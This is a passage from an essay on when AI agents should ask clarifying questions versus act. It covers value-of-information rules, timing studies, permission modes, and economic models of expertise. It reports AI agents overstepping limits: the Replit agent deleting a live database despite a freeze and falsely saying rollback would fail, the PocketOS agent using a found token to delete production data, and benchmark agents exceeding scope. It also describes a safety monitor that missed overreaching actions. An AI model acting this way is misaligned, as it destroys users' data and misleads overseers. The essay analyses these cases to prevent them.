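7. After a real answer, it updates the probabilities and starts again. If the manager says "finance", there is a one-in-three chance that they want the summary, so the expected loss is 3.3 minutes. That is less than the cost of another question, so the agent sends the full report.

Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In one game, the agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's disease, for 10. When each question took 0.05 points off the score, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the procedure and 3.65 with the best rival method, even though Dong and colleagues had tried nine settings for the rivals and counted the best.

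The procedure did worse when the penalty for asking was high. At 0.20 points per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. It must have kept asking when it should have stopped, probably because the model overestimated how much the answers would help. The model's probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, so the estimates were less reliable where the stakes were higher.

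The researchers also supplied the stakes, the burden of a question and the list of possible answers. In an office, somebody would have to set at least rough values for the stakes and the burden, for instance by treating any mistaken message to people outside the team as a serious error.

The procedure also evaluates questions one at a time. If two answers would change the agent's plan only in combination, each question appears to have no value, and the agent asks neither.

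### Other ways to score a question

Two other common measures leave out how much a mistake costs. Here is how all three would score the agent's questions:

| Question | Expected time saved | Added chance of getting everything right | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team? | 24 minutes | 30 points | 0.97 bits |
| Full report or summary? | 3 minutes | 20 points | 0.88 bits |
| Both together | 27 minutes | 60 points | 1.85 bits |

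*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE-Agent, which judges each question by how much the answer would raise its chance of correctly filling in all the fields required by the tool it is about to use. A tool for sending reports might have fields for the recipients, the file and the date. The agent lists possible ways to fill them in and estimates how likely the best one is to be right. In the example, its best version has a 40% chance. If it knew the team, it could pick the likelier version for that team and be right 70% of the time, a gain of 30 points.

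*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) had already ranked clarifying questions about written posts by how useful the likely answers would be. Suri and colleagues add the list of fields, which shows the agent exactly what is missing. Their score also penalizes asking about the same field twice. With that penalty, the agent asked 18% to 27% fewer questions and did about as well.

On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent running on GPT-4o got 59.7% of its tool calls right with 1.4 questions per task, while the best rival got 55.7% right with 2.6 questions. But SAGE-Agent still asked roughly one question per task when the request was complete, possibly because it treats every allowed value of an empty field as equally likely. It would give the two teams equal odds even if the last ten reports had all gone to finance. The most important missing information may also have no field. A tool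 for sending reports has a field for the recipient but probably none for what the manager wants the report to achieve.

The last column of the table shows information gain, which measures how much an answer is expected to narrow down what the user means. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the expected fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. An answer that settles which of two equally likely possibilities is right provides one bit. In the example, the two questions score almost the same, although one would save eight times as much time as the other. The measure can even rank a trivial question first. If eight chart colours are equally likely, asking about the colour provides three bits, while asking which of two teams the user means can't provide more than one.

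Calculating information gain exactly would require considering every possible user goal and reply. Deng and colleagues instead trained a small model to ask questions that make the user's true goal seem more likely. At run time, the model checks each tool's output and decides whether to ask a question. It raised the average success rate of five agents on customer-service tasks from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task.

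Success rose as agents were allowed more questions, then levelled off or fell. Deng and colleagues think that needless exchanges clutter the agent's context and distract it. If so, a question can also harm the agent's own work, and c should include that harm.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an agent, one that scores clarifying questions by their value and one that scores them by information gain. On ambiguous factual questions, the two gave answers of similar quality when the agent's answer was final. But with GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and a related method that asks until its uncertainty is low enough needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as the value-based version. The value-based version had a further advantage when users could correct a wrong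 answer, because it could count a correction as another source of information.

Thinking for longer doesn't seem to make a model do this calculation on its own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini without either scoring method, and it asked very few questions when they set its reasoning effort above low. It seemed to use the extra effort to improve its answer to a question it might have misunderstood.

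### Asking before the work depends on the answer

The value of an answer changes as the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. They propose a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

**value now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)**

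Here C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If asking at the start would have saved 24 minutes and half the work so far depends on the answer, asking now can save at most 12 minutes. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo its work, which is true of a sent email but often not of a draft.

Gulati and colleagues expected C to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because the goal affects nearly everything the agent does. They expected it to rise more slowly for missing inputs, such as which file to use, because fewer steps depend on them and the agent may find the file by searching.

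To test this, they took 84 incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues' collection and ran them more than 6,000 times with four models. Some runs had complete instructions, and some never received the missing detail. In the others, a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, as a share of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the test measures the effect of timing without depending on whether an agent notices the gap.

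The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts, for the two sets of tasks with the clearest results:

| Missing information | Complete instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
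| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as those that had it from the start. Agents that learned it 70% of the way through did no better than those that never learned it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway. But at that point it raised success only from 33% to 36%, which is about one more success among 28 pairs of models and tasks. The evidence that goal information becomes less useful over time is more convincing, though it comes from only 18 pairs.

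In code repair, by contrast, information given at 90% was still clearly better than none, though less useful than early information. This doesn't fit Gulati and colleagues' summary that any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking. Code may be easier to revise. Some of these tasks took only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which would hide some of the effect of timing. On a third set of tasks, in a simulated software firm, agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, and the timing of goal information made no reliable difference.

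Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in that simulated firm to see when models would choose to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt had told all three that important information might be missing. The two that asked seem to have done so too late for questions about the goal, but the evidence that such questions must come early is from the tool-use tasks, not from the tasks in these sessions.

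A deadline such as "the first 10%" would be hard to follow anyway, because an agent seldom knows how long a task will take. Asking just before the first step that depends on the missing detail would be more practical. It would also leave time to look around, which helps because agents notice few gaps before they start. Looking around first can waste very little work. In the simulated firm, none of the work done in the first 10% of a run was wasted, compared with up to 22% of the work done by the 90% point. The agent at the retailer can therefore open last quarter's report and the finance calendar before it asks anything, but it should settle which quarter the manager means before it builds the tables.

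### Several questions at once

Asking two questions in one message usually takes less of the user's time than interrupting them twice. In the earlier example, asking whether the manager wanted the full report or a summary wasn't worthwhile, because it would take 5 minutes and save only 3. But if the agent is already asking about the team, adding this question might take the manager only one extra minute, so the agent should include it.

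Sometimes the answer to one question makes another unnecessary. Suppose both questions would otherwise be worth asking, and r is the chance that the first answer also settles the second. Asking them separately costs c + (1 − r)c on average, while asking them together costs c plus a small extra amount e. It is therefore better to combine them when

**e < (1 − r)c**

If c is 5 minutes and e is 1 minute, the agent should combine the questions unless there is more than an 80% chance that the answer to the first will settle the second. If finance always gets the full report and regional sales always gets the summary, the agent should ask only about the team.

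Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that had to ask all its questions before it started cooking in a simulated kitchen. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Another agent, trained to ask questions as it worked, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The result shows that an agent can do well without interrupting the work. It doesn't prove that asking everything first is better, because the agents also chose their questions differently.

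An agent shouldn't delay an important question just to ask it along with others. If it needs to know the goal of a report, it should ask at once. It should save minor questions about layout until it shares the draft, when the manager will be looking at the report anyway.

### Working while the user is away

An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. Suppose the manager is in a two-hour meeting and the report takes 20 minutes to prepare. If the agent waits, the report is ready 20 minutes after the manager replies. If it prepares the version for finance in the meantime, the report has an 80% chance of being ready when the reply arrives. If the guess is wrong, the agent has wasted some computing but none of the manager's time, because it starts again and finishes 20 minutes after the reply, as it would have by waiting.

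Continuing to work also lowers c, because c no longer has to include much of the delay. The agent should start with work that both teams would need, such as checking the sales figures, then continue with the more likely version. It must hold off on any step it can't undo, which here means sending the report.

Unfinished work can still cause trouble if the guess behind it turns out to be wrong. Gulati and colleagues describe agents that were about halfway through a budget report when they learned that all figures should be in thousands. The agents converted the figures they had already written, which sometimes introduced rounding errors and left the report worse than if nobody had told them. Starting again from the original data may be safer, and it takes an agent little time.

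A finished draft can also make a guess look better than it is. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a model estimated a 45% chance of success on a programming task before starting work. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible solution, but the solution failed. An agent that has spent 20 minutes writing a report for finance has learned nothing about whether the manager meant finance, so it should keep its estimate at 80% and still wait for the answer.

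The agent should state its assumption in the question, for example "I'm preparing this for finance while I wait." It should also put the assumption at the top of the draft, because the manager may open the draft without reading the question.

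## When may an agent try an action instead of asking?

An agent may try an action instead of asking when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. Saving a draft report in the wrong folder meets that test, but emailing it to the wrong team doesn't.

### Why testing limits works for people

Suppose the analyst wonders whether anyone minds changes to the report template, and moves one column to find out. The breach is small because anyone can move the column back. A colleague who dislikes the change will probably say so the same day. Colleagues also tend to forgive the mistake because they don't expect a new person to know the rules.

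Little of this holds when an agent acts in a live system, one that customers or staff depend on. With enough access, an agent can delete a company's database as easily as a single file, so its first breach may also be its worst. Software responds at once, but usually only to confirm that a command ran. Deleting the wrong folder produces the same message as deleting the right one. The people who would object may not notice for days, and even if they forgive the agent, that won't restore the folder.

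Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal log of such mistakes. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

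### A test of unclear and dangerous requests

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. Its test, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 kinds of task involved in running software, such as deleting an old branch or silencing an alert. Each request has 32 versions, for a total of 2,208, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target, and how far any damage could spread. A vague version might mention "the old one" when several things fit that description.

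The study ran five combinations of model and harness with permission prompts turned off. A script compared the system before and after each run. An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but the results show that these percentages include only runs in which the agent acted. Across the five combinations, 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs crossed a boundary. For example, Claude Code with the model Haiku 4.5 acted safely in 21.4% of its runs and crossed a boundary in 27.0%, so it crossed a boundary in 55.8% of the runs in which it acted.

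The next table compares the two ends of each scale, with all five combinations pooled.

| What varied | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe runs, among those in which it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Action: clearest to vaguest | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% |
| Target: clearest to vaguest | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% |
| Possible damage: contained to widespread | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% |

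Agents had the most trouble with vague targets. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not nearly often enough. Hints that a mistake could do widespread damage barely affected whether they acted. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas danger alone gives it nothing to ask about. If so, an agent that stops only when information is missing will carry out a clear but dangerous request, so it needs a separate rule about consequences.

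The result about damage is limited because the test changed only the wording of the request, not the system. An agent that inspected the system might have had reason to treat both versions alike. Two of the three models were also small, and newer models may do better. The test also ran with prompts off, so it shows what agents do when nothing stops them, and not every firm runs them that way.

How often agents exceeded the proper scope also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues and moving project cards, 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. Those last tasks often involve shared settings, where a change meant for one item can affect many others.

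### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI agent from the programming company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Fortune (2025) reports that changes were frozen at the time and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr says the agent had been warned eleven times in capital letters.

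The agent's database queries had come back empty, and it apparently didn't know why. It later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. It isn't clear whether the agent knew the data was live. SaaStr itself hadn't realized the app used one database for both development and real records.

The agent could easily have asked, since Lemkin had been working with it for days. Afterwards it told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget.

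Replit then began separating development databases from live ones, which protects live records when an agent makes a bad guess during development. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can only plan, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

### PocketOS

The AI Incident Database dates the second deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes booking software for car-rental firms. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before they go live.

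According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database.

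The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It could have checked whether the live system used the same volume, or asked Crane. But asking "May I delete the staging volume?" might not have been enough, because anyone who shared the agent's mistaken belief could have said yes. In a useful question, the agent would have named the volume, said where the token came from, and admitted that it hadn't checked what else used the volume.

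PocketOS first had to use a three-month-old backup, because the newer ones were stored in the volume that the agent had deleted. Railway had recovered the missing data by 26 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirmed the recovery, and that it took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane.

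Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

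### A graded rule

The two incidents suggest sorting actions by what happens if the agent is wrong:

| Kind of action | Example at the retailer | May it replace a question? |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only check | Opening last quarter's report | Yes |
| Dry run | Listing the files a clean-up would delete | Yes |
| Change to a copy | Trying a new layout on a duplicate template | Yes |
| Reversible change to the agent's own work | Rewriting a draft with a version history | Yes, if the agent mentions it |
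| Change to something other people use | Altering the team's live template | No |
| Outward-facing action | Sending the report | No |
| Irreversible action | Deleting last year's sales records | No |

The agent can still take an action in the last three rows if the user has already named both the action and its target. If the manager writes "Email the report to finance", the agent doesn't need to ask for permission to send it.

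Even a read-only check can give an agent access that nobody meant it to have, as the PocketOS agent's search for a token did. Anthropic's automatic check on Claude Code's actions is supposed to block an agent from searching for other credentials after a login fails.

Trying an action also answers only some questions. A dry run can show which files a clean-up would delete, but not whether the manager wants them deleted.

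An action counts as reversible only if somebody notices the mistake while they can still undo it. The earlier rule for asking can include this. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is right, d the chance that someone notices a mistake in time, U the cost of undoing it, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of a question. Trying is then better than asking when

**(1 − p) × (dU + (1 − d)L) < c**

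Suppose an agent is considering deleting a folder that it is 90% sure is out of date. If the agent is wrong, restoring the folder would take 2 minutes, and losing it for good would waste 300. Asking first would take 5. If somebody is certain to notice a mistake in time, the expected loss from deleting is 0.2 minutes, so the agent should go ahead. If the chance of noticing is only 80%, the expected loss is about 6.2 minutes, so it should ask. A 48-hour undo period helps little if people open the folder once a quarter, because they are unlikely to notice the mistake before the period ends.

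An agent shouldn't have to make this calculation every time. Agents tend to overestimate p, and results from Ji and colleagues suggest that agents give L little attention. It is safer for the harness to enforce the last three rows, much as the Harvard hospitals listed the events that always required a call.

### Hard cases

An agent can draft an email without asking, then ask before sending it, because only the sent email reaches other people. Some mail programs hold a message for a few seconds after someone presses "send". That delay helps a person who notices a missing attachment, but not an agent that has addressed the email to the wrong team, because the agent won't learn of its mistake in those seconds.

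A schema change alters how a database is organized, and its risk depends on the kind of change. Adding an optional column usually doesn't affect existing data, and someone can remove the column later. Renaming a column can break every program that uses the old name, and dropping a column destroys the data in it.

An agent should try any of these on a copy first. A change that works there may still fail on real records, because development data can include sample records and incomplete content, as Replit warns. The agent should then show the user the exact change and the result of the trial before touching the live database. The software can also remove some of the danger. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of Prisma, a database tool, that has no reset command and verifies each step of a schema change.

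An agent should treat a deletion as irreversible if nobody has tested the backup. PocketOS had backups that disappeared along with the data, while Lemkin had a working rollback that the agent said was useless. Neither the existence of a backup nor an agent's opinion of it is good evidence of whether it works. If the agent has the access and the space, it can test the backup by restoring it to a separate location and comparing the two sets of data. It can often avoid the risk of losing data by archiving the old files instead of deleting them.

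### Permission modes and sandboxes

Agent products apply rules like these through permission modes, which determine what an agent can do without approval. Anthropic documents six for Claude Code:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and running read-only commands | Claude Code asks |
| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands in the working folder | Claude Code asks |
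| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Most reading and editing in the working folder, plus actions a second model approves | The second model blocks them |
| Don't ask | What Manual mode allows, plus actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still need approval |

These modes don't follow the graded rule exactly. Accept-edits mode, for instance, permits actions based more on where they take place than on whether anyone can undo them. It lets Claude delete files in the working folder, even though a file with no saved version may be gone for good.

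Auto mode, now the usual starting mode, comes closer. By default, the second model blocks live deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows Claude to delete jobs it created in the same session. A user can approve many of the blocked actions, but has to name the specific target. For example, telling Claude "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch.

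In March 2026 Anthropic tested the second model on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. It usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't asked for a force-push. The model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Asking a person about each action isn't necessarily safer, partly because people who are asked too often may approve requests without checking them carefully. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

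A written instruction is weaker than a permission rule. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, whereas instructions in a prompt only influence what the model tries to do. In auto mode, the second model treats "don't push" as a reason to block an action, but that protection can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message containing the instruction. Lemkin's eleven warnings were only instructions, and so were the rules against destructive commands that the PocketOS agent ignored.

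A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach, for instance by confining the agent to one folder with no network access. Inside it, the agent can try things it would otherwise have to ask about. Separate development databases and narrow access tokens work similarly. However, a sandbox can't contain an action that has to affect the outside world, such as delivering a quarterly report that the agent prepared inside it.

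### Asking for information and asking for permission

An agent asking for permission has already chosen an action and needs only a yes or no, while one asking for information needs the answer to help it choose. Anthropic's developer tools handle the two separately. The harness requests permission when Claude tries to use a restricted tool, but Claude decides when to ask a clarifying question, which comes with two to four options.

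A permission prompt is a poor substitute for a clarifying question. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" and three branches fit that description. If the agent picks one and requests permission to delete it, the user may approve without learning that there were two others. Asking "Which of these three do you mean?" shows the user that the request was ambiguous.

An automatic check can replace many permission prompts, but it can't supply missing information. In auto mode, the second model receives the user's messages and most of Claude's actions, but not the results of Claude's searches. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the second model has no way to check whether Claude found the job's name in a list or made it up. It can block the cancellation but can't determine which job the user meant.

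Reducing permission prompts can also reduce useful questions. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, and don't-ask mode disables its tool for asking clarifying questions. Auto mode may suit a programmer who will review every change before it goes live. It suits the quarterly report less well, because only the manager knows which team should get it. If the agent asks "Should I send this to finance or regional sales?" and the manager answers "Finance", that one exchange settles both where the report should go and whether the agent may send it.

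## Who should answer when asking becomes cheap?

Questions about how to do a task can increasingly go to a stronger AI model, because model answers are getting cheaper and people's time is not. Questions about what the user wants must still go to the user. Long before AI agents existed, economists studied a version of this problem by asking which problems a firm's experts should handle and which they should leave to everyone else.

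### Knowledge hierarchies

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) set out the standard model. Workers learn to solve common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, which is called management by exception. Training every worker to solve everything would be too expensive, and experts who did everything would spend most of their time on routine work.

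Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share F of them. Each question takes up a share h of a helper's day. A team of n workers then needs n × h × (1 − F) of the helper's time, so one full-time helper can serve

**n = 1 / (h(1 − F))**

workers. If workers solve 80% of their problems and each question takes a tenth of a day, one helper can serve 50 workers, who bring 10 questions a day between them.

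Suppose a better chat system halves the time each question takes. If the workers know as much as before, the helper can serve 100 of them. But the firm might instead respond by spending less on training, which would leave new workers knowing less and escalating more. If they learn only enough to solve 60% of their problems, the helper still serves 50 workers but answers 20 questions a day instead of 10.

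Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, use a simplified version of the model that shows why a firm might do this. Teaching a worker to solve a particular problem pays only if

**frequency of the problem × h × cost of the helper's time > cost of learning**

Suppose a helper's day costs $1,000 and training a worker to solve a problem costs $2 per working day. If asking about the problem takes a tenth of the helper's day, each question costs $100, so the training pays if the problem comes up on more than 2% of days. If the question takes half as long, the problem has to come up on more than 4% of days. Cheaper training lowers that threshold, so workers solve more problems themselves and ask less, and each helper can serve more of them.

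These hierarchies seem worth having. *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) estimates that dividing work this way raises the output of American law offices by at least 30%, compared with offices where lawyers don't specialize by level. The paper calls the effect substantial but not dramatic, because lawyers' problems vary a lot and solutions tend to be tailored to each client.

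### What happened when firms installed new technology

Bloom and colleagues begin with two jobs that technology changed in opposite ways. A century ago, an ambassador far from home could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government took too long. Faster communication took most of that power away. But nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they can look up more information.

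To test whether the same thing happens in firms, Bloom and colleagues used a 2006 survey of about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without head office's approval, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers combined the answers with records of each firm's technology.

One of the technologies was enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that puts a firm's orders, stocks, staff records and finances into one system, mainly making information easier to look up. Plant managers in firms with ERP had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than those in firms without it. Intranets, which mainly make it easier to communicate with head office, were associated with about 0.19 standard deviations less autonomy for plant managers. Software for designing and making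 products was associated with more autonomy for factory workers and with plant managers supervising more people. Intranets were also associated with less autonomy for workers, but that difference could be due to chance.

The effects are modest. Bloom and colleagues calculate that raising the share of firms with ERP by 20 percentage points would increase plant managers' autonomy by about 0.04 standard deviations. But they consider this substantial, because it would take a 38% rise in the proportion of employees with degrees to have about the same effect.

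Firms that already trusted their plant managers may also have been keener to buy ERP, so Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German home of the main ERP supplier, SAP. Firms nearer Walldorf were more likely to have ERP for reasons that probably had little to do with how they treated managers. This analysis also found that ERP increased autonomy, though its estimates were imprecise. The opposite effects of the two technologies are better evidence for the model, because both should have increased autonomy if they mainly helped units coordinate, or reduced it if they mainly helped bosses keep watch.

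For an AI agent, a searchable archive is like ERP, and a tool for messaging the user is like an intranet. If agents follow the same pattern, they will ask fewer questions at a firm that writes down its conventions and more at one that only makes its managers easier to reach.

### Adding AI to the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model of this kind. In the model, people who know less become workers, and those who know more become "solvers", who help with the problems workers can't solve. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can do either job, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice.

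The results depend on how the AI's knowledge compares with people's. Basic AI has about as much knowledge as a worker had before AI arrived, and advanced AI has about as much as a solver had.

| Kind of AI | What happens to people's jobs | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, basic | AI takes on routine work, and some workers become solvers | The most knowledgeable, and the least knowledgeable only if the AI is good enough |
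| Autonomous, advanced | AI helps the least knowledgeable workers, and some solvers go back to routine work | The most and the least knowledgeable |
| Non-autonomous | The least knowledgeable people work with AI advice, and others work without it | Mainly the least knowledgeable, if the AI is good enough to be worth asking |

Autonomous AI always lowers the pay of people who know exactly as much as it does, because firms can use an agent instead. AI that only advises doesn't compete with workers for routine jobs, but it can compete with experts to give advice. A government that restricted AI to advising would reduce inequality, but total output would be lower than with autonomous AI.

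In this model, an agent that can't solve a problem passes it on. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, object that real AI also produces wrong answers that look right, so someone who knows the subject must check its work. They expect firms to hire fewer but more skilled juniors to do the checking when AI does the workers' tasks. When AI assists workers instead, firms can hire people who know less. In all four arrangements they examine, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. A firm that dismisses its senior staff early could therefore have nobody to handle the exceptions.

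Other replies change different assumptions. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, considers what would happen if computing power became plentiful enough to be free. Autonomous AI that knew more than nearly everyone would then do most of the work. If equally capable AI could only advise, people would keep their jobs and their wages would become more equal. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) points out that Ide and Talamàs treat the cost of communication as fixed, although AI might reduce that too, for instance by summarizing a problem before it reaches the expert.

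The most useful reply for the quarterly report is *The Turing Valley* (2024), which drops the assumption that people and AIs can be ranked against each other. Each problem in the paper requires two kinds of knowledge, and a person or an AI can be strong in one and weak in the other. Suppose an agent has enough analytical skill for 90% of tasks but enough local knowledge for only 30%, and the manager has enough for 50% and 95%. If the two requirements are unrelated, the agent alone can complete 27% of tasks and the manager alone about 48%. If they pool what they know, they can complete about 86%. The agent asks the manager because the manager has local knowledge it lacks, even though the agent is the better analyst.

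### One person and many agents

The same formula gives a rough limit on how many agents one person can oversee. Agents work faster than people, so it helps to put it in minutes. If each agent does k tasks an hour, asks about a share 1 − F of them, and takes up t minutes of the manager's time per question, the limit is

**n = 60 / (k × t × (1 − F))**

Suppose each agent does two tasks an hour and asks about 20% of them, and each question takes five minutes of a manager's time, including the interruption. A manager who did nothing else could oversee 30 agents. If the agents became four times faster but still needed to ask about 20% of their tasks, the manager could oversee only seven, because each agent would ask four times as often. For the manager to oversee 30 again, the agents would have to handle 95% of their tasks without asking.

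This counts only the questions, so an agent that guesses looks better than one that asks. If the manager also spends v minutes checking each task, as Xu and colleagues would expect, the limit becomes

**n = 60 / (k × (v + t(1 − F)))**

If checking each task takes one minute, the manager in the original example can oversee 15 agents instead of 30. Even if the agents never asked anything, checking would limit the manager to 30.

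Both limits are also too high in practice, because questions don't arrive at even intervals. In a simple queueing model, a five-minute question takes an average of 10 minutes to be answered, including the wait, if the manager is busy half the time, and 50 minutes if the manager is busy 90% of the time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that firms need to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many errors, and that the number will depend on the work. A manager could probably oversee more agents that draft reports than agents that send them.

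Memory can raise the limit, since one stored answer can serve many agents with almost no extra work. Agents should keep nearly any answer that is likely to be needed again, however easy it is to ask, according to the condition for when learning is worthwhile.

Better agents can make their overseer less valuable. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a person who helps AI agents earns n × (z − a), where n is the number of agents, z is the share of problems the person can solve, and a is the share the agents can solve alone. Suppose helping with one problem takes a tenth of the person's time (h = 0.1) and the person can solve 95% of problems. If the agents solve 80%, the person oversees 50 of them and earns 7.5, measured in solved problems. If the agents improve to 90%, the person oversees 100 but earns 5, because they can help with only 5% of each agent's problems. Someone who could solve every problem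 would earn 10 either way. Users are close to that position when the question is about what they want, since a better agent is no more able to tell which team a manager has in mind.

### Agents that ask a stronger model

An agent can also take its questions to a stronger AI. Ide and Talamàs's main model excludes this possibility because all its AI agents know the same things and would have nothing to ask one another. In an extension of the model, weaker AI stays in use alongside stronger AI if it needs much less computing power, and some developers now build agents that combine the two.

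Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheaper model that does the whole task and consults a more capable one when it gets stuck. With advice from the larger Opus, the mid-range model Sonnet solved 2.7 percentage points more problems on a programming test than it did alone, and cost 11.9% less. Some of that saving may have come from turning off extended reasoning, which Sonnet used only when it worked alone. On a test of finding obscure facts online, advice from Opus raised the score of Haiku, the smallest of the three, from 19.7% to 41.2%. With advice, Haiku still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but cost 85% less per task. This is the trade-off in Garicano's model, in which easier access to help lets a firm rely on less knowledgeable frontline workers.

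Whether to consult depends on how much more reliable the stronger model is. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes the choice in terms of the cost of continuing, the cost of escalating and the cost of a wrong answer. Leaving out the cost of continuing, an agent should consult a stronger model when

**(s − p)L > c**

where s is the chance that the stronger model is right, p the chance that the agent is right, L the loss from a mistake and c the cost of consulting. Suppose an agent is 70% likely to find the error in a set of sales figures, a stronger model is 90% likely to, and a mistake would waste 60 minutes. Consulting is then worth up to 12 minutes. But if the question is which team the manager meant, both models have only the same files to go on, so s is about equal to p and consulting is worth almost nothing.

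In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested how much the timing of advice matters. They had Gemini 3 Flash do the work and let it consult the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro up to four times per task. In one version, the AI coordinating the work decided when to consult. In another, a small separate program called ARIA decided, based on how far along the task was, whether the latest output contained an error and whether the agent had already had advice. ARIA had learned from earlier tasks, with a penalty for each consultation. The table shows the success rate and the cost of running each test.

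| Arrangement | Software repair | Command-line tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
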